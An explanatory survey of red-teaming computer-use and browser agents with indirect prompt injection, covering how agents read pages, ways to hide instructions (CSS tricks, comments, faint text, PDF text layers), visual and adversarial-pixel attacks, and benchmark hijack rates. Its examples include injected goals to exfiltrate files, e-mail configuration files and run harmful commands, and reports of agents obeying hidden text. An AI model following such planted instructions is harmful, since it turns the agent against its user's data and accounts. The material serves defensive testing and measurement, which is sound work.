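# Red-teaming computer-use agents with hidden instructions, doctored images and spoofed pages

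## How a computer-use agent reads a page and how a page can give it orders

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a whole computer for its user by moving the mouse, typing, opening files and often running commands. A browser agent acts only inside a web browser. People give both ordinary errands, such as comparing prices or answering e-mail, which require reading material that strangers wrote. Some strangers write for the agent rather than for human visitors, hoping to turn it against its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Before releasing an agent, developers have people attack it in this way and count how often it obeys. The public sees these counts as percentages, but it is unclear how well they predict hijacks in real use. That depends largely on how the agent perceives a page and what the testers put in front of it.

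### Observe, decide, act, observe again

These agents are built around a language model, which takes in text and images and produces text. The model cannot click on anything itself, so a surrounding program, which developers call a harness, does the clicking. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the process in five steps. The harness sends the model the user's task, checks the reply for one or more actions, and runs them in order. It then captures the updated screen and sends the model the picture, repeating the cycle until a reply contains no actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes nearly the same cycle for the Claude models. The model may also produce written reasoning before it acts. The one introduced in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reasons through current and past screenshots before choosing the next step.

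The user takes no part in most of these rounds. Both companies also let the model return several actions at once, such as clicking, typing and pressing Enter. Because one batch can complete a multi-step operation, Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm risky steps to place the check before each action.

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, a benchmark that runs web agents on older and newer designs of the same sites, write the loop as a formula. The website is in some underlying state that the agent never sees directly. What the agent gets at step $t$ is an observation $o_t$, and it then draws a response $y_t$ from a probability distribution:

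$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_{1:t},\; y_{1:t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with trained parameters $\theta$, and the history $h_t$ contains every observation so far and the model's earlier responses. The harness extracts an action from $y_t$ and runs it, which changes the state and so the next observation. Because a long run of screenshots can exceed the model's context window or confuse it, many agents keep only the latest observation and the earlier responses.

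An attacker who controls only a page can influence the agent only through $o$. But if the agent copies the injected instruction into its own written plan, the instruction stays in the history even after the page has dropped out of it.

### What the agent receives when it "looks" at a page

A web page can reach the model in several forms. *WebArena* (2023), an environment for testing web agents, offers the raw page code, which is a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM), a screenshot, and the accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a more compact version of the DOM that keeps the elements relevant to displaying the page's contents. Screen readers for blind people use the same kind of structure, and site authors can add descriptive labels to it. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* recommended such labels to site owners because the agent in Atlas, a browser OpenAI has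 since retired, used them to interpret pages.

Some harnesses also extract the page's visible text and pass it to the model as plain text. Some draw numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the model can match what it sees to entries in the tree. On a full desktop, the agent can also receive the output of its own actions. *Spider2-V* (2024), which tests agents on data-science and engineering software, feeds execution errors back to the agent.

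Current products mix these forms. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model can request the accessibility tree, the visible text or a screenshot, switching between them as the page requires. Reading the tree often takes less processing than reading a screenshot, but the tree may have no useful entry for an interface drawn as an image, so the model uses screenshots there. By default the tree covers only visible elements, but a setting adds those outside the visible part of the page. Anthropic's computer-use tool uses only screenshots and screen coordinates. OpenAI's guide describes a third arrangement, in which the model writes short scripts that can inspect the DOM.

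Two agents can open the same address and receive different inputs, such as page code or a screenshot, so hidden text may reach one and not the other. In *VPI-Bench*, a set of 306 test cases built around instructions visible on the screen, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) object that much of the earlier work placed its attacks in page code, which an agent that relies on screenshots never sees. A good score on such a test doesn't show whether that agent would have resisted the attacks if it had seen them.

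### What each kind of agent can damage

A hijacked browser agent can do whatever the user's open accounts allow. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the browser extension reads pages, types, clicks and fills in forms with the user's existing logins, while work on local files requires a separate desktop application. For most people, access to the logins is enough to cause serious harm, because they open email, shopping accounts and the employer's internal systems.

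A computer-use agent can also act on the computer itself, for example by reading a private document, deleting a folder, or running a command that changes how the computer behaves from then on. Anthropic's example of a computer-use request includes a command line and a file editor, which Claude typically uses alongside the mouse and keyboard. In VPI-Bench, 71.6% of the test cases need this kind of system access.

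A tester who wants to know what an injection could do has to check which functions the agent actually has, because the product label isn't enough to tell. Anthropic's browser tool, for example, includes one function for uploading files and another for running scripts inside the page, and both are off unless the developer turns them on.

### Instructions that arrive as data

An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party places in content the agent reads while doing the user's task. The idea goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Until then, researchers had mostly thought of the attacker as the person typing to the model, trying to talk it out of its rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that applications had begun to fetch web pages, e-mails and documents and pass them to the model. An attacker could put instructions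 in one of those sources, and if a user's innocent question led the application to retrieve them, the model might follow them.

Greshake and colleagues tried this attack on synthetic applications and on real products, including Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4. A chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page influenced the model even when the user could not see them. These demonstrations showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it would. The systems of the time mostly answered questions, so a typical result was a distorted summary or a link to a scam site. Greshake and colleagues expected worse from systems that act with little oversight, as agents that click and type do.

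Greshake and colleagues argue that a model can't simply tell the user's words from the page's because retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions", and they compare processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program. As the formula above shows, whatever the page contributes becomes part of the input on which the model bases its response, and the same parameters process that text and the user's request. In Anthropic's loop, the harness returns each screenshot in a message with the role "user", inside a block that labels it as the result of an action. Training can teach the model to give such blocks less authority, but the label is just more input, and nothing inside the model enforces it. A conventional database can accept a command and its data through separate channels and never execute what comes in as data, but these models have no equivalent safeguard.

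Banning all instructions from pages would not help either. A checkout form that asks for a postcode before showing the delivery cost is giving an instruction, and an agent that ignored it could not shop. OpenAI instead treats only direct instructions from the user as permission, and never text on the screen, however urgent it sounds. To apply that rule, the model has to judge at each step whether an action serves what the user asked for, on a page the attacker may have designed to confuse it. Developers can train a model to judge well almost always, but no one has shown how to guarantee it. Anthropic acknowledges in the documentation for both of its current tools that Claude will sometimes follow instructions in page content that conflict with the user's.

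### One test case from start to finish

This example is invented, but all its elements appear in VPI-Bench. A tester wants to know whether an agent shopping for its user will give away a private file. She saves a document with made-up bank details on a virtual computer. She also builds a copy of a shopping site and, on the page for the cheapest glasses, adds a notice with instructions for the agent to fetch that document and enter its contents in a form. Then she asks the agent to buy the cheapest glasses.

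The agent takes a screenshot of the shop's front page, searches for glasses, sorts the results by price and opens the first one. The next screenshot shows the product, the price and the notice. So far, every action has followed from the user's request. If the agent now puts the glasses in the basket and pays, the attack has failed. If it opens the document, goes back to the browser, types in the account number and submits the form, the attacker has the number. A checking program compares the data submitted through the form with the planted document. The tester made up the numbers in that document, so a match means the file's contents left the machine.

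Real runs can have less clear outcomes. The agent may open the document, then stop to warn the user. It may type the number but never submit the form, though OpenAI's guide treats typing sensitive data into a form as transmission. It may choose another listing and never see the notice. The final percentage depends on how the tester scores such runs.

Every test of this kind needs a user's task, a page, an attacker's goal and a monitored environment. Cao and colleagues divide their cases in nearly the same way, but instead of the attacker's goal they list the injected prompt that carries it. They keep the goal in a record that the graders use and the agent cannot see.

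The user's task has to be harmless, because otherwise testers can't tell whether the agent obeyed the attacker or its user. The choice of task also affects the result, sometimes greatly. When Cao and colleagues asked an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reply to e-mails, it started on the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases. When they asked it to summarise e-mails, it did so in 16.67%. Their explanation is that replying already involves sending things, so the injected request looks like a plausible next step. These figures cover one model on one platform, but a hijack rate is hard to interpret unless the user tasks are reported with it.

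The page should resemble one the agent would visit in real use. Cao and colleagues built theirs from screenshots and close imitations of existing services. They assume the attacker doesn't break into the real services and only has to run a shop listing or send an e-mail. The goal has to lie outside the user's request and be specific enough to check. The environment keeps real people's data out of reach and must contain whatever the goal requires. If the bank document weren't on the virtual computer, an agent that tried to steal it would find nothing, and a careless checker would record the run as safe.

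### Who runs these tests, and what hangs on them

A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses before real attackers do, and a pre-deployment red team does this before a model or product is released to the public. Developers run their own red teams. Anthropic, for example, has an internal team and automated attackers, hires outside professionals, and says it takes part in external challenges that compare robustness across the industry. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models before release. Academic groups usually work from outside the companies and test models already on sale. Cao and colleagues, most of them at the National University of Singapore, tested commercial models from several companies.

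Red-teaming results help developers decide who gets the agent and how much it may do on its own. When OpenAI released its browser agent Operator in January 2025, it reported that the underlying model had recognised all but one of the injections in an early internal red-teaming session, but did not say how many there were. It still limited the release to US subscribers to one plan, added a second model to watch for suspicious content, and required users to supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as e-mail.

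When Anthropic piloted its browser extension in August 2025, it reported that attacks had succeeded in 23.6% of trials over 123 test cases, and in 11.2% after it added safeguards. Anthropic said it ran all these tests in "autonomous mode", in which the agent asks for far fewer confirmations. It went ahead with the pilot partly to learn what its tests had missed. Internal testing, it said in a statement reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), "can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse in the real world". Simon Willison, a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, quoted the figures and called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He didn't dispute the measurement, but he and Anthropic disagreed about how much risk is tolerable in a product that can act on someone's accounts.

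By November 2025 the attack success rate on an internal test had fallen to about 1%, against an automated attacker with 100 attempts per test environment. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* described that as a "meaningful risk". The company still opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan, saying the improvements had informed the decision. In 2026 it made the extension generally available on all paid plans and let the agent act without approval for each action, again citing test results. By then Anthropic was testing with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Of the attacks that reached the model, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with all safeguards on, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic adds new attacks that work to a library it uses to train later models.

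The same announcement reports that 16.7% of the newer attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the 1% figure from November 2025, even with that month's strongest safeguards in place. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic had also changed its grading and the model's reasoning settings in the meantime. But most of the gap probably comes from the newer attacks, which would mean that the 1% depended on the attacks used and was not a property of the agent alone.

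## Hidden text and which agents can read it

An injection can fail because the model refused it or because it never reached the model. In both cases, the agent completes its task normally, so an outside observer can't tell which happened. Hidden text, which is in a page's code but not visible to human visitors, is especially likely not to reach the model, so a tester who uses it has to know which agents receive it.

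### Hidden from whom

In July 2026 someone filed a bug report with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant. To the project's maintainers, it looked like an ordinary complaint about a crash. The underlying text also contained an HTML comment, which browsers don't display, telling the project's own AI agent to copy out an access token. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out that the maintainer and the agent read two different documents. They found the report in a survey of hidden text on the code-hosting site GitHub.

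*What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026), a paper on deceptive page design, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a person perceives on a page and what a program can extract from it. A person perceives only the visible channel of a page $w$, written $\mathrm{vis}(w)$. Programs can also extract invisible text, metadata and other signals that don't appear on the screen.

For testing agents, a single extractable channel is too coarse, because most agents read only part of what a program could extract. If $\mathrm{obs}_m(w)$ is what an agent receives in observation mode $m$, such as a screenshot or page code, then the hidden text that can influence it is

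$$\mathrm{obs}_m(w) \setminus \mathrm{vis}(w),$$

the part of its input that a person looking at the page would not perceive. For an agent that reads page code, this can amount to whole paragraphs. For an agent that reads screenshots it is nearly empty, though not quite, as the faint text described below shows.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) examines tools that turn Word files into text for a model. Two of them passed on words formatted as hidden without distinguishing them from the rest. An agent can also miss text that people see, because extractors that read only the body of a document skip footers, footnotes and text boxes. For example, it can overlook a condition printed at the foot of a contract.

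### The classes of hidden text

Browsers never display some parts of a page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a study based on a web crawl, lists four of these that can carry hidden instructions: comments, metadata, the structured data that site owners write for search engines, and the HTTP headers that a server sends before the page.

Other hidden text is ordinary page text that the styling conceals. Khodayari and colleagues list ten ways to do this. A page can set text not to display, clip it away, or put it in a box no more than one pixel wide or high. It can shrink the letters to a pixel, make them fully transparent, or match their colour to the background. It can also place the text far off-screen or outside the visible part of the page, cover it with another element, or push it behind one. To check whether text was hidden, the researchers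 loaded the page in an automated Chrome browser, waited 30 seconds for its scripts to run, and inspected the element that held the text.

Files that a computer-use agent opens can hide text in similar ways. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes PDFs with switched-off layers, transparent letters and white text on a white background. People have found white-on-white text in many academic papers. *When Skills Lie* (2026) covers skill files, which are documents that teach an agent a procedure. The model receives the raw file, including any comments that a user would not see in the formatted version. Nakibly and Babo also describe invisible Unicode characters, which can spell out an entire message.

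The table shows what normally reaches an agent in each observation mode. This assumes that a screenshot captures only the part of the page on display, and that the text extractor removes the tags, keeps the words and ignores the page's styling.

| Class of text | Screenshot | Raw page code | Extracted text | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set not to display | No | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
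| Moved off-screen | No | Yes | Yes | Usually yes |
| One-pixel text | Nothing legible | Yes | Yes | Usually yes |
| Exactly the background colour | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nearly the background colour | Yes, faintly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comments | No | Yes | No | No |
| Image descriptions | No | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| Metadata | No | Yes | Usually no | Usually no |

The accessibility tree generally omits elements that a page hides from all users, contains no colour information, and includes the image descriptions that blind users need. A page's author can also hide an element from screen readers, which removes it from the tree but leaves it visible on the screen.

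Some harnesses behave differently from what the table shows. An extractor that gets the rendered text from the browser omits anything set not to display. Anthropic's browser tool leaves off-screen elements out of its tree by default. HTTP headers reach the model only if the harness passes on the server's whole response. Whether text is hidden also depends on where the file is displayed. GitHub removes styling that would hide text, but some documentation sites apply it to the same file.

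There are agents at both ends of the table. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) reports that Browser Use, an open-source browser agent, appended the page's HTML to the model's prompt. The agents in *SnapGuard* (2026) see the page only as a screenshot. On a full desktop, the question of what an agent can read also applies outside web pages, because a harness can request an accessibility tree from the operating system. The tree in *OSWorld* (2024), a test environment for computer-use agents, gives each element's type, state and position on the screen.

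### When a zero measures the channel

Cao and colleagues object to attacks placed in page code. A tester who hides instructions in the HTML comments of 100 pages, for example, will record no hijacks by an agent that works only from screenshots, even if its model would follow any instruction it saw.

Let $N$ be the number of test cases, $D$ the number in which the instruction entered the model's input, and $H$ the number of hijacks. Provided $D$ is not zero,

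$$\frac{H}{N} = \frac{D}{N} \times \frac{H}{D}.$$

The attack success rate over all cases is the share of instructions that arrived multiplied by $H/D$, the share of those that the agent obeyed. If 40 of 100 instructions arrive and 8 succeed, the attack success rate is 8%, but the agent obeyed 20% of what it received. If none arrive, $H/D$ is undefined, and a tester who reports 0% as evidence of resistance has no data to support it.

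Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 attacks from GitHub against five models standing in for the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When the researchers stripped HTML comments from the input, none of the models carried out any, though they were no more resistant than before.

Users are still protected from hidden text when an agent scores zero because its harness doesn't read page code, so $H/N$ matters to someone deciding whether to use that product today. But the protection lasts only as long as the harness stays the same, and it disappears when the developer adds a function that reads page code.

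The format of a page also affects whether a model follows instructions hidden in it. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from their crawl and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They supplied each page as plain text, as HTML, as a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and as the server's raw response. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on snapshots and 0.2% on raw responses. The researchers attribute the difference to page code, which shows the model where the text was hidden, whereas in plain text the injection looks like any other sentence on the page.

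Part of the gap arose because the inputs were too long for some of the models, which caused errors in 20.3% of runs with HTML and 25.8% with raw responses. Khodayari and colleagues warn against reading the low rates for these two formats as resistance. The plain-text figure may be too low for a different reason, because removing the tags also removes comments, and the page text never includes headers. If the sample included injections in comments or headers, the rate among those that reached the model was above 3.9%. These results come from a single summarising task, not from agents that act.

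### A page about bins and a quiz with an extra question

Two people ran small tests of their own in 2026 and published enough detail to show what arrived.

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested the system of AI agents he runs at home. He published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI readers. He put them in a comment, a block set not to display, white text on a white background, an image description, a one-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers, and a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The instructions included running a command, e-mailing his configuration files to an outside address and telling him that a £52 subscription was free.

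Text extraction dropped the comment and the image description, but the other four instructions reached the model, where they looked like the rest of the page. Saxton asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send e-mail. All three answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not follow them. He then checked for new files, tasks, sent mail and extra agents, and found none.

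There were no hijacks in 12 deliveries, 3 of which were of the visible note rather than hidden text. Six instructions and three routes made 18 deliveries possible, but the other 6 didn't take place. An agent reading the accessibility tree would probably have received a different set: the white text, the image description and the note. Saxton doesn't rely on the good result, writing that "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". A program outside the model blocks any agent that has read a page from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of that run.

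*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz PDF with five printed questions and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical on the page, but its text layer, which software reads when it extracts or searches a PDF, held a sixth problem. The layer also contained a request for any AI solver to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. Howard asked two assistants, Claude and Codex, for a complete worked answer sheet in fresh sessions.

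Neither assistant added a question when given the plain version, but both solved the sixth problem correctly when given the doctored one. Claude said that the problem was not on the printed page and that it had included it for completeness. Codex said it treated embedded notes to AI as content rather than instructions, but solved the problem anyway. Neither complied with the more unusual requests.

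Howard could not see how either assistant processed the file, but the solved equation proves that the hidden text was read. The pattern also fits Cao and colleagues' finding that agents handling e-mail more readily followed an injection that resembled the user's task, since an extra algebra problem looks like part of an algebra quiz. It is debatable whether solving it counts as a hijack, because the result is harmless but someone other than the user had added to the work. Howard ran each assistant once per version and says that this cannot give a failure rate.

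### Faint text that a screenshot carries

An attacker can exploit the small difference between what people notice in a screenshot and what an agent can read in it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Both work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. Comet's assistant let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers put instructions in an image in faint light blue text on yellow, which people tend to miss. Comet extracted the text and passed it to its model without separating it from the user's question, and the instructions then directed the assistant's use of its browser tools.

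Chaikin and Sahib suspected that text-recognition software had read the words, but could not confirm it because Comet's code is not public. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. Their post demonstrates the attack but gives no success rate.

Text in exactly the background colour leaves no trace in a screenshot, but if the colour is slightly different, software can detect the difference in pixel values even when a person would miss it. Khodayari and colleagues count text as colour-hidden when its contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Many pale grey captions fall below that ratio and are still readable, so the colour-hidden class probably includes both text that doesn't appear in a screenshot and text that a screenshot agent could read.

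Chaikin and Sahib also tested a browser called Fellou, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but was vulnerable to visible ones. It sent a page's visible text to its model in a way that let the text override the user's instructions, even when the user had only asked it to open the site.

### Cases that strain the definition

Text is best called hidden when a person using the page normally, including scrolling, would not perceive it. By that standard, Saxton's visible note is an injection but not hidden text, because people could read it even though many would skip a paragraph addressed to AI assistants. Such notes also occur without obvious malice. Saxton found a vendor's documentation that told any AI reading it to fetch an index file first. A visible note can reach an agent in all four observation modes, so testers can use it to compare a screenshot agent more fairly with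 one that reads code.

Text below the fold (further down than the first screenful) isn't hidden from a person either, because people scroll. Khodayari and colleagues nevertheless include text outside the visible area among their hiding techniques, and it accounts for 1,802 of their cases. By that rule, most of any long article is hidden when the page opens. A screenshot agent sees such text only if the user's task leads it far enough down the page. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 38,675 attacked pages and their clean copies, avoids this problem by capturing the full length of each page in one screenshot. The text is then always in the picture, but an agent that captures one screenful at a time might never have reached it.

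Site authors routinely move accessibility labels off-screen for blind visitors, so that only screen readers announce them. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* treats accessibility attributes as a small, functional gap that harmless pages have. A defence that deleted everything a sighted person can't see would also delete the labels that OpenAI recommended to site owners to help its agent.

Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could help detect injections, but on GitHub, flagging all hidden text would produce almost entirely false alarms. Nakibly and Babo found 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments there that still contained hidden text after they filtered out automatic markers. Most of this text was notes to human editors, disabled text and traces of software tools. They confirmed text addressed to AI in 2,281 of the 4.9 million, fewer than 1 in 2,000, and most of those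 were not attacks.

Instructions can also be hidden without invisible text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDFs, cites attacks that alter a font so that a person sees normal text on the page while text extraction gives the model different words. Those words count as hidden because nobody looking at the page could see them.

### Proof that the instruction arrived

In a good test, the tester records what the harness sends to the model at every step and confirms that it includes the planted instruction. For text modes, searching the log is enough. For screenshots, the tester has to keep the images and check that the words are inside the frame and legible at the resolution the model received.

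A model may miss injected words even when they are legible. When Chen and colleagues asked models to spot injections, GPT-5.4 nano had an F1 score of 78 on its best text format and 38 on screenshots. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The log can confirm that the words reached the model, but not that the model could read them.

In *RedTeamCUA*, a framework for attacking computer-use agents in a sandbox, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) noticed that GPT-4o often failed to reach the page with the injection. They point out that this doesn't show how it would behave once there, and they added a setting that starts the agent at the injection. This setting removes navigation failures, but a tester still has to check that the observation mode passes the text to the agent.

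Before any agent runs, Chen and colleagues convert each page into HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. They use a model to verify that the injection appears in all four formats and that the clean copy of the page looks harmless in all four. If a pair fails, they move the injection elsewhere on the page and try again, up to three times. About 30% of the pairs built from real websites were dropped at this stage. The rule also changes what the benchmark measures, because an HTML comment isn't visible in a screenshot and can't pass unless it is moved. For the 246 injections that Chen and colleagues label as comments, the label presumably refers to where the injection was found.

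Restricting a test to one reliable channel is simpler. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) uses only the accessibility tree, partly because the injected text then appears in the agent's input exactly as written. In a side test on a calendar site, attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 cases with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 with screenshots added, a difference well within chance. This supports leaving screenshots out of this benchmark, but it doesn't show how an agent with only screenshots would have fared.

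*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) is an automated system for attacking web agents. It first runs the user's task without an attack and records the messages between the agent and its model. It uses this record to find page elements that the agent takes in, and puts the injection in one of them. If the attack fails, it examines the new record and tries another element or another wording. Such a record also lets a tester distinguish an instruction that never reached the model, which needs a different place on the page, from one that the model read but did not follow.

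Outsiders testing a closed product usually have no such log. They can plant a harmless fact in the same place, hide it the same way, and ask a question that only this fact answers. A correct answer proves that text hidden this way reaches the model, but a wrong answer is less conclusive because the model may have received the fact and ignored it.

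## Instructions in images, pop-ups and altered pixels

An agent that works from screenshots doesn't see comments in the page code, so an attacker has to put something on the screen to reach it. Researchers use the term "visual injection" for two different attacks of this kind. In one, the attacker displays an instruction in ordinary words, for example in a pop-up or an e-mail, and the model reads it as a person could. In the other, the attacker changes the colours of some pixels by amounts calculated in advance to steer a particular model. The altered image can look like a normal advert or product photo and contain no written instructions.

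### What the attacker needs to know about the model

Someone who writes an instruction in words doesn't need to know which model will read it. The same pop-up can work on agents from several companies, though it works better on some models than on others.

*Not an A11y* (2026), a study of attacks on Android agents, distinguishes where an attacker puts an injection from the channel through which the agent receives it. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of web-agent security, describes ordinary page text as effective against every type of agent, and words drawn inside an image as a threat to those that use screenshots.

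To compute pixels, the attacker normally needs the model itself. A model that accepts images is a long chain of arithmetic, so anyone who has its parameters can work out how a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log P_\theta(s^* \mid x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

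Here $x$ is the screenshot and $s^*$ is the output the attacker wants, such as a command to click a certain button. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that output. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel, which helps keep the picture looking normal. If the attacker controls only one image on the page, $\delta$ must be zero outside that image.

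Anyone can download the parameters of an open model, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish those of their leading commercial models. An attacker can compute altered pixels on an open model and then try them on a closed one, where they may lose most of their effect.

### Pop-ups in 2024

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), an early test of readable attacks, used pop-ups that most people would recognise and ignore. It added them to tasks in OSWorld and in VisualWebArena, whose web tasks require an agent to look at images. The agents clicked the pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and their success rate on the user's task fell by 47%. Neither telling the agents to ignore pop-ups nor labelling the pop-ups as advertisements helped.

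These figures are for 2024 agents, and the study counted an attack as successful as soon as the agent clicked. Cao and colleagues object that a click is a shallow result, since the study didn't track what the agent might leak or delete afterwards. They also argue that the high rates depended on the attacker knowing things a real attacker might not.

### VPI-Bench

VPI-Bench, which Cao and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tracks what the agent does after it clicks. Its 306 test cases use imitations of five services. Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News have 79 cases each, in which the injection appears as a pop-up over a page made from real screenshots. The injection arrives as a message in the 46 cases that use an e-mail client and the 23 that use the chat service Messenger. The user asks for something ordinary, such as the cheapest glasses,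 the cheapest hotel in New York, a summary of the news, or replies to messages.

The attacker wants private data in 20.6% of the cases, an unauthorised action such as deleting a file or running a command in 24.5%, and both in 54.9%. Cao and colleagues gave 219 cases to computer-use agents and the other 87 to browser agents. The computer-use cases mostly involve files on the local machine, while the browser cases involve files on Google Drive or the user's messages. Each agent ran its cases three times.

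The table lists the attempt rate first, which is the percentage of test cases in which the agent began to pursue the attacker's goal. The attack success rate comes second and is the percentage of test cases in which the agent completed that goal.

| Service | Computer-use cases | Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | Browser cases | GPT-5, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
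| Amazon | 60 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 19 | 100 / 96.5 |
| Booking.com | 60 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19 | 100 / 84.2 |
| BBC News | 60 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 19 | 100 / 96.5 |
| Messenger | 13 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 10 | 80.0 / 76.7 |
| E-mail | 26 | 46.2 / 44.9 | 38.5 / 37.2 | 20 | 56.7 / 50.0 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't represent current agents, but they show how much a result depends on the model and the setting. Sonnet 3.7, the newer of the two Claude models, followed pop-ups far more often than Sonnet 3.5. Cao and colleagues sorted the logs by behaviour and found that Sonnet 3.5 had recognised the attack in 64.4% of the Booking.com cases and Sonnet 3.7 in only 16.7%. Sonnet 3.5's advantage disappeared on Messenger and e-mail, where it completed about half of the attacks. On e-mail, fewer than 16% of attacks were recognised.

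Cao and colleagues offer two reasons for the low rates on BBC News: summarising the news doesn't require the user's files, and pop-ups are unusual on that site, which makes them less believable. Both reasons fit their finding that an injection works better when it resembles the user's task, but they can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 was given the same request and attempted the attacker's goal in every BBC case.

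Some of the percentages rest on very few cases. In the abstract, Cao and colleagues say that computer-use agents were deceived at rates of up to 51%. That figure comes from Sonnet 3.5 on Messenger, where attacks succeeded in 20 of 39 runs, covering 13 cases. Even the 60 Amazon cases cover only eight attacker goals, with variants that may differ only in which file the agent should upload. Running each case three times shows how much one agent varies from run to run, but not how it would respond to a differently designed pop-up.

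Cao and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the injection matters. On Messenger and e-mail, they showed it to the agent either in the first screenshot, for example as the first e-mail in the inbox, or in a later one. Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections and Sonnet 3.7 to early ones, but this difference may be due to chance, since the two services have only 39 computer-use cases between them. The rates stayed high in both arrangements, which suggests that an agent already busy with the user's task is not safe.

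In another experiment, they added a warning to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, to watch for prompt injection and disobey any on-screen instructions that didn't match the user's intent. They tested it with Sonnet 3.7 in both roles and with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as browser agents. The warning lowered the rates in some combinations of model and service and raised them in others, with no significant effect overall. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found with simpler warnings in 2024.

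### Did the browser agents see the attack or read it in the code?

The injected words in VPI-Bench appear both on the screen and in the page's HTML. Cao and colleagues intended this so that the same page could also attack agents that read code. The browser agents ran on Browser Use, the framework that appended page code to the model's prompt, so a hijacked agent may never have used the image of the page. The 96.5% attack success rate against GPT-5 on Amazon therefore measures its vulnerability to the whole page, not to the image alone. The rates for Anthropic's computer-use agent are better evidence about visual injection because that agent relies on screenshots.

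Cao and colleagues write that all six browser models used visual perception, but DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, one of the six, as a text-only model. Its attempt rates were identical to GPT-5's on all five services, at 100% on the three sites with pop-ups, 80.0% on Messenger and 56.7% on e-mail. If DeepSeek-V3 received only text, as seems likely, these attacks didn't require vision. GPT-5's results give no reason to think that the screenshots mattered, though they don't prove that it ignored them.

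The gap between browser and computer-use agents is hard to interpret for the same reason. Cao and colleagues credit the lower computer-use rates to Anthropic's training against injections and to an extra layer of protection around the model. But Sonnet 3.7 ran in both groups with the same training. On Amazon, attacks succeeded in 100% of its browser cases and 31.7% of its computer-use cases, and the extra layer could explain that difference. On Messenger, the computer-use rate was higher, at 46.2% compared with 16.7% in the browser. The test cases, the harness and the channel all differed along with the protection, so the comparison can't show which one caused the gap.

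### From altered pixels to a changed file

For an attack with a computed image to work, the image must influence what the model writes, the harness must find a valid action in the model's reply, and that action must work on the actual computer. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted how many attacks passed each step.

Liu and colleagues placed an altered image of 700 by 500 pixels on two pages they controlled, a project page and a copy of a Chinese technical blog. The attacker wanted the agent to open a terminal and enter a harmful command, such as one that copied a private key or stopped a service. Combining 15 such goals with two pages and four user tasks gave 120 cases. Five open models ran each case once, for 600 runs in total. The researchers computed the images separately for each model, using that model's parameters.

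| Model | Model's output contains the target command | Harness accepts it as the target action | Computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
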